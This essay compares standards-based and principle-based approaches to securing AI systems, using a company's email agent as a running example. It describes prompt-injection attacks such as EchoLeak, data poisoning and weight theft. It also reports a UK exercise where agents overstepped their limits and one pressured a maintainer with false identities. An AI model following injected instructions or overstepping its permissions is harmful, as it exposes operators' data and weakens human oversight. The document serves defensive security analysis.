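# Principle-based and standards-based security for fast-changing AI systems

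## What principles, standards and judgement mean in AI security

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and accounts they can reach, from theft, tampering and misuse. It also means keeping the systems from doing damage when nobody has attacked them. An organisation has to decide how much protection is enough. It can follow a written standard from a recognised body, work from broad security goals and its own experts' judgement, or decide requirement by requirement, with fixed rules for well-understood problems and discretion for the rest. Engineers and regulators have long faced this choice, but it is harder with AI because many of the relevant standards are new or unfinished, or do not cover the problem at hand.

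Suppose a company is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. The company connects its staff's email to an AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, accounts or other software. The agent summarises messages, looks up files and drafts replies. Someone on the security team asks what happens if an outsider sends an email containing instructions for the agent. This attack is called prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads make it act against its operator's wishes. The team finds access reviews, supplier checks and an incident procedure in the certified security programme, but nothing about prompt injection.

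The auditor did nothing wrong. ISO/IEC 27001 first appeared in 2005, and its latest revision dates from 2022, according to IBM's *ISO 27001*. The term "prompt injection" dates from the same year, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The standard's requirements on suppliers, access control and risk assessment still apply to AI tools, according to Sonomos' vendor guide *ISO 27001 and AI Tools*, so a team can enter prompt injection among its risks, but only if it thinks to do so.

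*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data from an organisation by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and reported no sign that attackers had used it. Many organisations now use tools of this kind. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers in US states and territories, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier (cited in Help Net Security, *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, 2026).

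### The vocabulary

A *principle* is a stated security goal that leaves the means to the organisation, such as "give each agent only the access its task needs". A *rule* names the exact action to take or avoid, such as "the email agent must not open attachments from outside the company". Neither protects anything until someone puts a *control* in place. A control is a single technical or organisational safeguard, such as an access review or a network allowlist (a list of the only addresses a system may contact). A *baseline* is the minimum set of controls that every organisation of a given class should have.

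A *standard* is a technical document of requirements that a recognised body issues and against which an assessor can judge conformity. It can contain principles as well as rules, so it may differ from a principle only in who wrote it and whether an outsider can assess an organisation against it. Some publications are called standards but contain only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, which a company can follow but cannot be certified against. It came out in October 2026 and, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, gives about a page of advice on each of a dozen or so attacks. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, does lead to a certificate, and BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, recommends it as the next step for holders of ISO/IEC 27001. However, according to an unsigned web guide, *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard leaves technical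 security to ISO/IEC 27001, which has no controls specific to AI. If that is right, the company with the email agent could buy a second certificate without having to adopt any security controls specific to AI.

A *best practice* is a method that practitioners widely accept as the most effective known. It needs a track record but no official document, and for AI that track record is often limited. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe best practices for monitoring AI systems after deployment as "nascent". A good deal of writing about AI agents uses "best practice" where "promising practice" would be more accurate.

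*Compliance* is meeting the written requirements, whether or not the system is secure as a result. *Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is as secure as its owner claims. Singh (2026), in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, imagines an AI assistant that passes its security review and whose vendor has all the right certificates. In this scenario, an employee gets the assistant to disclose its confidential operating instructions in casual conversation weeks later. The company with the email agent is in much the same position. Its certificate remains valid the day after the agent goes live, but nobody there has evidence about how the agent handles a hostile email.

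In *principle-based practice*, the organisation writes down its goals and its experts choose how to meet them. In *judgement-led practice*, experts decide case by case, with or without written goals. People often treat the two as a single approach because both rely on experts, although only the first requires written goals. Suppose the head of security decides that the email agent must get a person's approval before sending anything. If the company has a written principle on agent access, a colleague can argue that her decision is too strict or too lax for that principle. Without one, her decision rests on her experience alone, and a colleague who disagrees has no text to cite.

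Written texts can also hand a decision over to judgement on purpose. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports, the agencies advise organisations to start or resume such work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. What should satisfy the leadership is left to the leadership. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order of September 2026. It implies nothing about capability.)

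On 27 October, NIST published a purer example of principles, ten tenets for managing the identities of AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should leave a record that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Principles can set goals that are not yet achievable, whereas a certification requirement has to be achievable for anyone to pass.

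### From a goal to an exact configuration

Principles and rules differ by degree. Here is one requirement, to limit what the email agent may do, written at four levels of detail.

| Level | Requirement | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent has only the access that its task needs. | What the task needs, and how to enforce the limit |
| Bounded goal | While the agent processes a message, it has no more privileges than the sender of that message. | Which privileges each kind of sender has, and how to establish who the sender is |
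| Rule | The agent reaches the network only through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. | Which addresses go on the list, and who watches the gateway |
| Exact configuration | The agent's account can read one mailbox and send nothing. The gateway permits connections to the company's mail server on port 443 and refuses all others. Credentials expire after 15 minutes. | Almost nothing |

The goal and the rule both follow the October practices, where the three agencies list them together under one heading. The bounded goal adapts a suggestion by Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that David C recommends for its simplicity. The exact configuration is a made-up example.

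An auditor could check the configuration in minutes by reading a settings file. To check the goal, they would have to judge what the agent's task is and argue about it with the company. But the configuration becomes wrong as soon as the company changes its mail provider, while the goal still applies. A system can also meet a detailed requirement without achieving its purpose. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a web page caused a coding assistant to send code and credentials to an outside service. That service was on the tool's default allowlist, so the tool would have passed an audit that checked only whether an allowlist existed.

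Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the same idea to the regulation of the most advanced AI systems. They add that a rule's drafters settle its content in advance, whereas the content of a principle takes shape later, when the regulated company interprets it and acts. They also argue that the right level of detail can differ between requirements and change over time. For the email agent, the company might well want an exact configuration for network access but only a goal for how much the agent may do without asking a person.

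Legal scholars have written about this spectrum for decades, but they use the word "standard" differently from engineers. Schuett and colleagues use the example of a motorway, where a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Legal scholars usually call the second kind of requirement a "standard", as in Louis Kaplow's classic article "Rules Versus Standards" (1992). To a lawyer, then, a standard is an open-ended norm that somebody interprets after the fact, whereas to an engineer it is a published document, often full of precise requirements. These meanings are nearly opposite, so a lawyer who argues for "standards over rules" in AI may be arguing against what a security engineer calls a standard.

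### What AI adds to ordinary security

Much of the company's problem is familiar. The agent has an account, a credential and a set of permissions, and NIST said in August 2026 that many of the identity problems around agents have plagued identity systems for decades. But some kinds of risk are new. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, lists hostile content that a model reads, models made insecure by tampering with their training, and models that take harmful actions without any hostile input. Model theft is another new kind of risk.

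Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers fixed SQL injection with a technique that keeps commands and data apart whatever the text contains. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal distinction between instructions and data. Filters that look for known phrases help little, since an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction. David C advises assuming that an attacker will sometimes confuse the model, and using safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do when that happens. A requirement should therefore specify something a company can do, such as keeping an agent that reads outside email away from privileged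 tools, because no company can currently comply with "prevent prompt injection".

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips false or manipulated material into the data a model learns from. The resulting flaw persists in the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so there is no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find. The weights are also worth stealing, because whoever copies them has the model. Ordinary access controls provide most of the protection against an outside thief. Under the October practices, developers should also watch for channels through which an agent under test could copy its own weights or run a model unobserved.

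Established security habits are least suited to harm without an attacker. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people outside the exercise. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. This is evidence that such behaviour happens, but Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading it as a failure rate for commercial products. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do at their most capable.

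The three US agencies call these events "SI control incidents", meaning that an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* draws attention to the word "uninstructed", which excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do, including through prompt injection. So if the email agent forwards a confidential contract to a stranger, the event is a control incident or a conventional attack depending on its cause, which the company may not know for some time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop that ordinary monitoring can miss both prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, and that incidents are hard to reproduce because a model may respond differently the next time.

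ISO/IEC 27090 covers poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, but according to ISO27001security, it largely disregards accidents, design flaws and other failures without a malicious party. A company could work through all of it and still have little guidance on an agent that oversteps its limits without being attacked.

### How a standard comes about

ISO and IEC, which publish ISO/IEC 27001, develop standards through committees of national members. Once the members accept a proposal, a working group of experts writes a draft. National bodies collect comments in their countries and vote, the experts revise the draft, and the members vote on a final draft before publication. The committee then reviews the standard periodically and confirms, revises or withdraws it. ISO/IEC 27090 went through these stages between 2022 and 2026. BSI published a draft for British readers in April 2025 (*Draft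 ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity*, 2025), and the final draft was ready by February 2026. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes the slow pace to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree, which also makes the result widely acceptable.

NIST staff draft guidance, the public comments on it, and the agency decides without a vote by national members. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a project on agent identity in February and invited comments until April. It drew more than 600 responses, which shaped the ten tenets that followed in October. Organisations outside government are generally free to ignore NIST guidance.

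In the European Union, a standard can gain legal weight through the *presumption of conformity*. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular law. If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that whoever meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. The presumption applies only to those requirements, and an authority can still rebut it. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show with its own evidence that it satisfies the law. The EU's AI Act uses this mechanism for high-risk AI systems. Publication alone does not give an international document such as ISO/IEC 27090 this status. The guide *ISO/IEC 42001* lists prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, among the European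 standards being prepared for the Act. The "pr" marks it as a draft, and a draft gives no presumption.

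## The case for standards

A company shopping for an AI email agent can compare prices and try out how well each product drafts a reply, but it cannot see how well each vendor protects the mailboxes that the product reads. If one vendor spends heavily on security, a rival spends almost nothing, and both advertise "enterprise-grade protection", buyers cannot tell them apart and have no reason to pay more for the first product. Its vendor then cannot recover the extra cost and will be tempted to cut it. Supporters of standards begin with this problem. If an outsider tests every vendor against the same published requirements, the careful vendor can show buyers its test results, and buyers know which results to ask for.

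Most buyers could not design such a test themselves. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, note that large firms can employ AI specialists or hire consultants, while small and medium-sized firms are much less likely to be able to afford either. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cite a World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them. Without a standard, every hospital and bank must decide for itself what counts as secure, and some will get it wrong.

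A written baseline also lets organisations learn from the failures of others. Rules about closing the accounts of departing staff, or testing that backups can be restored, seem obvious now because other organisations suffered without them. For AI, such lessons may be hard to learn any other way. Gekker and colleagues argue that publicly disclosed attacks are only a fraction of the total, and that government agencies and very large companies see techniques that most researchers never do. If those organisations help write a standard, a small company can protect itself against attacks its own staff have never heard of.

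Exact requirements make security easier to buy, sell and audit. If a contract requires "a review of the agent's access every three months", suppliers can quote a price and the customer can compare bids. Both are much harder if the contract requires "appropriate access management". According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, US federal procurement rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Betancourt (2026), a lawyer, writes in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that align with NIST's frameworks as more secure. Her remark concerns reputation and does not show whether such organisations suffer fewer breaches.

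### How certification to ISO/IEC 27001 works

ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how to run a security programme and largely lets the company choose its safeguards. The company first chooses the *scope*, the offices, systems and activities that the programme covers. It could certify its data centre and leave out the office where staff use the email agent. A buyer therefore needs to read the scope before relying on the certificate.

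The next step is the *risk assessment*. The company decides how much risk it will accept, then lists the ways information within the scope could leak, change or become unavailable. It estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk and names a person who owns it. For the email agent, the company might list the risk that an outsider's message makes the agent forward a confidential file, rate the likelihood as high and the consequences as severe, and name the head of IT as the owner.

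The company has to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it makes a significant change. Connecting an AI agent to everyone's email is surely a significant change. Supporters of the standard can fairly argue that it requires the company to reassess at the right moment, even though it does not mention prompt injection.

The company then *chooses its controls*. It can reduce each risk, avoid the activity that causes it, share it (with an insurer, for example) or accept it. It can take controls from any source, but it must compare its choices with the 93 controls in an annex to the standard to check that it has not overlooked any necessary ones. It records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it uses and why, whether they are in place yet, and why it has left out any of the 93. Two certified companies can have quite different controls, so this statement is often more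 informative to a customer than the certificate.

Before the outside audit, the company audits itself and its management reviews the results. An independent certification body then audits it in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what it has written down. They might ask for the latest access review, pick a few accounts from it and check that the company removed the permissions marked for removal. A serious failure, such as having no working risk assessment, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it.

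The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for *surveillance*, a shorter check that covers part of the programme, including recent changes and earlier problems. *Renewal* requires a fuller audit before the certificate expires. If the company connects an agent the day after an audit, its duty to reassess the risk applies immediately, but the agent could run for most of a year before an outside auditor asks about it.

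### Adapting an existing catalogue to AI

Standards bodies can adapt existing security controls to new technologies. SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and control enhancements, and NIST has selected baselines from them for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An *overlay* adjusts a selection of controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI development. So far, NIST has published a concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay.

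In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and the moderate baseline in place. Its staff start from a NIST catalogue of attacks on AI and match each attack and its countermeasures to existing controls. They then note which controls the organisation should already have and tailor the selection to the intended use. The outline applies this method to two business processes, one in which a model predicts when machines will need maintenance and another in which a model screens job applicants' CVs and learns from the results of later interviews and hires.

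The outline's worked example is AC-06, least privilege, the same goal as in the four versions of the email agent's requirement earlier.

| Part of the entry | Content for AC-06 |
|---|---|
| Existing requirement | Users, and processes acting for them, have only the access that their assigned tasks need. |
| Already in the moderate baseline | Yes |
| When it applies | Continuously, through training, deployment and maintenance |
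| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system through its company-wide identity system. |
| Change to the requirement | None |
| Added explanation | The organisation sets minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. |

The addition is small but useful. A pipeline is an automated sequence that moves data and updates a model. In the recruitment example, someone checking the original control might look only at the recruiters' accounts. With the overlay, they would also check whether the pipeline that collects new CVs can alter the records of past hires, because an attacker who took over that pipeline could poison the model's training data.

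NIST adds explanation to all 11 controls in the outline's sample table but does not reword any of their requirements. For the control on vulnerability scanning, it also recommends a value for a setting that organisations normally choose themselves. This supports the view that much of AI security is existing security applied to new components. However, the sample is small and concerns predictive models, and the email agent would need one of the overlays for agents. NIST also asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

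The overlays give buyers less of a common test than a certificate would. NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply", so two vendors could truthfully claim to use the same overlay and have hardly any controls in common. A customer who wants to compare them would have to name the controls in the contract.

### What specialists want from AI security standards

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others published in July 2026, ranks standards against other ways of improving AI security. The researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven more experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers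 counted the substantial efforts already under way. They combined the results in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The final term divides the expected benefit equally among the existing efforts and the proposed new one. AI security standards ranked seventh on the published list of cost-effective priorities and did not make the list of the ten most important. By raw score they ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness, but the researchers left protocols for auditing AI companies off that list because those protocols were already on the other one.

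Neither ranking is strong evidence. The researchers converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into values of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the step from 4 to 5 counts for 90 points. Standards averaged 32.50, and the project in tenth place averaged 35.20. At most 14 people voted, so if one expert had raised their rating of standards from 4 to 5, the average would have risen by at least six points and standards would have been in the top ten. The cost-effectiveness formula favours cheap and neglected work, and a shared hub of security resources came first in that ranking with an importance score of only 8.75.

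In their agenda, Gekker and colleagues argue that ambiguous standards lead to inconsistent interpretation even within one company, which leaves gaps. They give no data for this, but it is easy to imagine. If two teams were told to "adequately protect" the email agent's credentials, one might store them in an encrypted vault and replace them daily, while the other might keep them in a password-protected spreadsheet. Gekker and colleagues want measurable requirements instead. A standard for protecting model weights should specify encryption, access controls and network separation. A standard for monitoring should specify how quickly a system must detect an attack and how many false alarms are acceptable.

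They also want a standard to specify how organisations should handle emerging threats that it does not cover, using a risk-based decision framework. This is a considerable concession, because experts must then make some decisions themselves even under a very precise standard. The standard can still control how they decide, for instance by requiring the head of security to assess any newly reported type of attack within ten days and record the decision. An auditor could then check that the assessment took place on time, but would find it harder to check whether it was right.

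Some of the authors disclose that they stand to gain from the agenda. Two of them co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing, assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and they hold equity in it. The disclosure lists the expansion of AI security standards among the recommendations that could enlarge Irregular's market. The company's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. A third author, Everett Smith, co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, which other parts of the agenda recommend. RAND gave the disclosure to independent peer reviewers and asked them to look for signs of bias. That is a sensible precaution, but the case for standards still comes partly from people who would sell services to companies trying to meet them.

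### Who should write the standards

The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo discuss AI governance in general, with security as one part. They compare government regulation with voluntary standards that private bodies develop through open processes, and they prefer the private standards as the best of several imperfect options. They argue that the people who build and deploy AI hold most of the technical knowledge. Government agencies struggle to recruit these experts when salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000. Private bodies can also start work without waiting for legal authority, and their standards can apply across borders.

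Advocates of standards are sceptical about principles on their own. A company can endorse "accountability" or "robustness" without changing anything it does, and they cite critics who call this ethics washing. They argue that a standard turns the principle into measures that somebody can implement and an outsider can verify.

Mueller and Yoo concede many obstacles, beginning with the fact that nobody has to follow a voluntary standard. Companies readily adopt standards that make products work together, because they would otherwise lose customers, but they have less reason to adopt one that only adds costs. Mueller and Yoo answer that companies will often comply to avoid stricter regulation, and that compliance can serve as evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. The first answer depends on a believable threat of regulation. Elsewhere they describe growing hostility to federal agencies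 under the second Trump administration, which they treat as a reason to prefer a system that is cheap for the government to run. That hostility also makes the threat of regulation less believable.

Industry may also capture the process. Large companies can pay staff to work on standards full time, while most civil society groups cannot. "Consensus" is also usually defined as something short of unanimity. In Mueller and Yoo's example, a body could declare a consensus even though civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants. They also expect chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to keep one another in check, since their interests differ.

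Companies might also move to whichever standards body has the weakest requirements. Mueller and Yoo expect public criticism to discourage this. That seems plausible for a standard on discrimination, but less so for one on storing an agent's credentials, because few members of the public would read it.

Speed also conflicts with legitimacy in standards bodies, because a quick vote may shut out participants with few resources and hearing everybody may take years. Governments can interfere even in private bodies. Mueller and Yoo cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in a leadership election at a telecommunications standards body, representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to prove they had voted for Huawei's candidate.

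They reserve some of their sharpest criticism for ISO and IEC. Independent experts and civil society groups have no formal way to take part directly, and each national body sets its own rules for admitting them. The standards are also expensive. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, cost 199 Swiss francs in July 2025. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument for private standards and still think the most prominent AI standards come from the wrong kind of organisation.

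### Whether standards hold back better methods

Critics often object that written requirements tie companies to inferior methods. Suppose a standard required every email agent to have a filter for known prompt-injection phrases. A company might find that keeping the agent away from privileged tools protects it far better. It would still have to pay for the filter, and might have less money left for the better method.

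This objection applies mainly to standards that prescribe exact methods. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission, and it can add new safeguards at any time. NIST likewise expects organisations to tailor its overlays to their needs.

Mueller and Yoo add that the danger comes mostly from compulsion. When a regulator prescribes a method, companies have to keep using it until the regulator changes the rule, even if everyone knows of a better one. Voluntary standards have to compete for users. Wi-Fi became the main way of connecting devices to local networks because it had better range and speed than Bluetooth, which many people had expected to win. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many governments backed a set of internet standards that ISO had planned in advance, but they proved too complicated. The rival Internet Engineering Task Force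 (IETF) judged proposals by whether working versions performed well, and its protocols prevailed.

These examples are less reassuring for security than for networking. Anyone could notice that Wi-Fi was faster, but it is much harder to tell which of two standards for AI agents prevents more attacks, because a company that suffers no breach may have been lucky. Buyers need standards because they cannot see how secure a product is, and they struggle to choose between competing standards for the same reason.

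Voluntary standards can also become compulsory in practice, as SP 800-53 has for many US government contractors. A supplier with a better method then needs a way to depart from the standard. Mueller and Yoo mention that the legal scholar Cary Coglianese proposed waivers from binding regulations for companies that want to use a newer method. A customer could put the same kind of waiver in a contract. The company with the email agent could then drop the phrase filter once it had shown that its own safeguards stop the same attacks.

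## The case for principles and expert judgement

The company needs a waiver only because the contract named a particular tool. If the contract had instead required that "a hostile email must not be able to make the agent release company files", the company could have chosen its own safeguards from the start and replaced them whenever it found better ones. Supporters of principles prefer such requirements wherever the technology and the attacks keep changing.

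Supporters of principles argue that whoever writes a checklist has to know how people will use a product, what it will connect to and which attacks it will face. According to UKAuthority, Helen L, head of technical assurance at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that checklists work best for a known use in a static environment where threats barely change. The email agent meets none of these conditions. Staff find new uses for it, the vendor can replace the underlying model, and anyone in the world can send it a message.

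A fixed defence also shows attackers what they have to get around. If every email agent must filter the same published list of phrases, an attacker can check a message against the list before sending it. Helen L added that a technique available only to well-funded attackers today can soon become an off-the-shelf tool. A requirement that was strict enough when a company bought a product may therefore be too weak a few years later.

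Matt Spencer, a researcher at the University of Warwick, connects judgement with "requisite variety", an idea from the study of control systems. A controller can keep a system stable only if it has enough different responses to the things that can go wrong. A checklist has a fixed set of responses, but an expert can devise a new one when faced with a new attack. Spencer's policy report *Assurance by Principle* (2023) describes the NCSC's reforms as an attempt to use this human ability as a source of security.

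A security goal can remain valid after changes that make an exact configuration wrong. Organisations have checked people's identities with passwords, smart cards and fingerprint readers, but the goal of knowing who is asking for access before granting it has stayed the same.

### Design principles from 1975

The best-known examples of such lasting goals come from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems". They listed eight principles for designing protection in large computers shared by many people. They added two from physical security, work factor and compromise recording, which they thought applied less well to computers.

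| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple enough to check. |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object. |
| Open design | Do not rely on attackers being ignorant of the design. |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys instead of one. |
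| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the access the job needs. |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit. |
| Work factor | Compare the cost of breaking in with the attacker's resources. |
| Compromise recording | Keep reliable evidence of any break-in. |

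*Least privilege* is the easiest principle to apply to an AI agent. An agent that summarises one employee's email needs to read only that employee's mailbox, but if the employee lends the agent their account, the agent also gets their access to the payroll system. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

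The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because agents are persistent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that an agent may try several routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. Even an agent with tight limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The company therefore has to limit the agent's account and remove old passwords and keys from the files the agent can read.

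*Complete mediation* means checking the agent's authority at every step, not only when it logs in. Many agents carry an access token, a piece of data that grants access to whoever presents it. If the token lasts a month, the system can be relying on a decision that is a month old. Saltzer and Schroeder were already sceptical of designs that saved time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority might have changed since. For the email agent, a gateway outside the model could check each request against the current task. If the agent asked for the customer database while summarising a message, the gateway would block the request.

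*Fail-safe defaults* deny access in any case that nobody has thought about. Saltzer and Schroeder favour them because the resulting mistakes are easier to notice. If a system allows only what is on a list, a forgotten entry blocks someone, who complains, and the company corrects it. An entry forgotten from a list of what to block lets someone in and may go unnoticed for years. A filter for known prompt-injection phrases has this second weakness, because it lets through every phrase missing from its list. An email agent with a fail-safe default would have no access to a newly installed tool until someone granted it, and would stop working if its gateway crashed.

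These principles were written for computers without language models, and they still help secure agents half a century later. That is good evidence that goals can last, although people remember the principles that proved useful and forget the others. The principles leave the hardest decisions open. If an agent's task is to "help staff with their email", someone still has to decide whether it needs ten years of old messages. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one might be acceptable, but its designers should review it.

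### How the NCSC moved away from checklists

The UK spent decades certifying products before its security agency turned to principles. According to Spencer, the US government launched the first standardised scheme for evaluating computer security in 1985. Its evaluations were slow and expensive. Common Criteria, an international scheme from the 1990s, spread the cost by letting several countries recognise the same certificate. It also gained a reputation for being slow and expensive, and researchers found vulnerabilities in products it had certified.

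In 2011 the UK launched a lighter national scheme, Commercial Product Assurance, in which an evaluator checked a product against detailed design requirements for its category and passed or failed it. People soon complained about cost, delay and "tick box" security, and some vendors never took part. The UK stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 and announced in 2020 that it would phase out the national scheme too.

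The problems went beyond delay. Whoever writes a standard that prescribes a product's design shares responsibility if the design turns out to be insecure. Officials also worried that buyers would choose a certified product over a better uncertified one because the certificate would protect them from blame after a breach.

Safety engineering offered an alternative. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 165 of the people on board. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, criticised regulations that imposed "solutions" instead of "objectives" and had fallen behind the technology. He recommended that the main regulations set objectives and that operators maintain a *safety case*, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that their installation was safe. British security officials had also published principles for cloud services in 2014, because government departments could no longer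 walk into a data centre and inspect it.

The NCSC set out *principles-based assurance* in a 2021 white paper. The agency would state the security outcomes it wanted and let vendors show how they achieved them, rather than specify how to build a product. *The Future of NCSC Technical Assurance*, by the secure communications vendor Armour Comms, gives an example from the white paper: technology must not silently default to operating insecurely. A messaging app could meet this requirement by refusing to send an unencrypted message, or by warning the user and asking what to do. The requirement is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

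The NCSC divided its principles into three groups, as NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* explains. Seven concern *development*, including the security of the vendor and of the place where it writes the software. Six concern *design and functionality*, meaning how well the product resists attack and whether its security features work. Five cover the product's life after sale (*through-life*), when the vendor has to keep it secure. The development principles ask the vendor to:

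- design for what users need
- enable its developers
- manage risks from suppliers
- secure its development environment
- review and test frequently
- manage changes effectively
- build for the product's whole life

Most of these principles apply to an AI agent with little reinterpretation. For example, an agent's vendor usually depends on another company's model, so "manage risks from suppliers" covers the possibility that someone tampered with that model's training.

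However, in December 2022 Duncan A, the NCSC's technical director for assurance, conceded in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that the published principles were not precise enough for building a repeatable assurance case. The agency therefore began to write *Assurance Principles and Claims* documents, which break each principle down into statements that an assessor can test. A later version of the same web page, *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)*, calls these documents "a set of standards". Even the leading example of principles-based security now has written standards beneath its principles, though a vendor has much more freedom to change them than it had under the old scheme.

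### From a principle to the evidence

These documents use a method called *claims, arguments, evidence*. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield developed it in the 1990s at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people justify claims in practice. A *claim* is a statement about the product that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a fact that supports or rebuts a claim. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a claim. A diagram of the claims branches like a tree.

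In the NCSC's example, the claim is that a product protects itself from persistent compromise, in which an attacker gets in and stays in. The argument divides this into two sub-claims: the product detects and acts on a compromise within two seconds, and it then stops operating. For evidence, an independent test facility attacks the product, measures its response time and checks whether it has stopped.

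A good assessor should notice a gap in this tree. A device could stop within two seconds and still be compromised when someone switches it back on. The tree needs a third sub-claim, perhaps that the device starts only from software it has verified. Someone who checked only the two existing sub-claims would miss the gap, because both could be true while the main claim was false.

Here is a made-up tree for the email agent.

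| Part of the tree | Content |
|---|---|
| Principle | The agent has only the access that its task needs. |
| Claim | An outsider's email cannot cause company files to leave the company through the agent. |
| Argument | The agent has two ways to send a file out, by email and over the network. If the company closes both, a confused model still cannot release anything. |
| Sub-claim A | The agent's account cannot send email. |
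| Evidence for A | The account's permissions, and a test in which assessors tell the agent to send a message and then check the mail server's records |
| Sub-claim B | The agent can connect only to the company's mail server. |
| Evidence for B | The gateway's settings, and attempts to reach other addresses from the agent's software |

Suppose both sub-claims are true and the tests support them. An assessor with a two-item checklist would pass the agent, even though the main claim is false. An assessor who examined the argument would ask whether a file could leave some other way, and would find that the agent also drafts replies. An outsider's email could make it copy a confidential price list into a draft, which an employee might send without reading closely.

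Specialists call such a condition a *defeater*. Spencer explains that the original method focused on the positive case, which raised concerns about confirmation bias. A newer version, Assurance 2.0, also requires assessors to look for defeaters and record them. Older evaluations could be very thorough about the small claims, but the people who wrote the standard decided how those claims added up to a secure product. A claims tree records that reasoning, so a buyer or another assessor can disagree with it.

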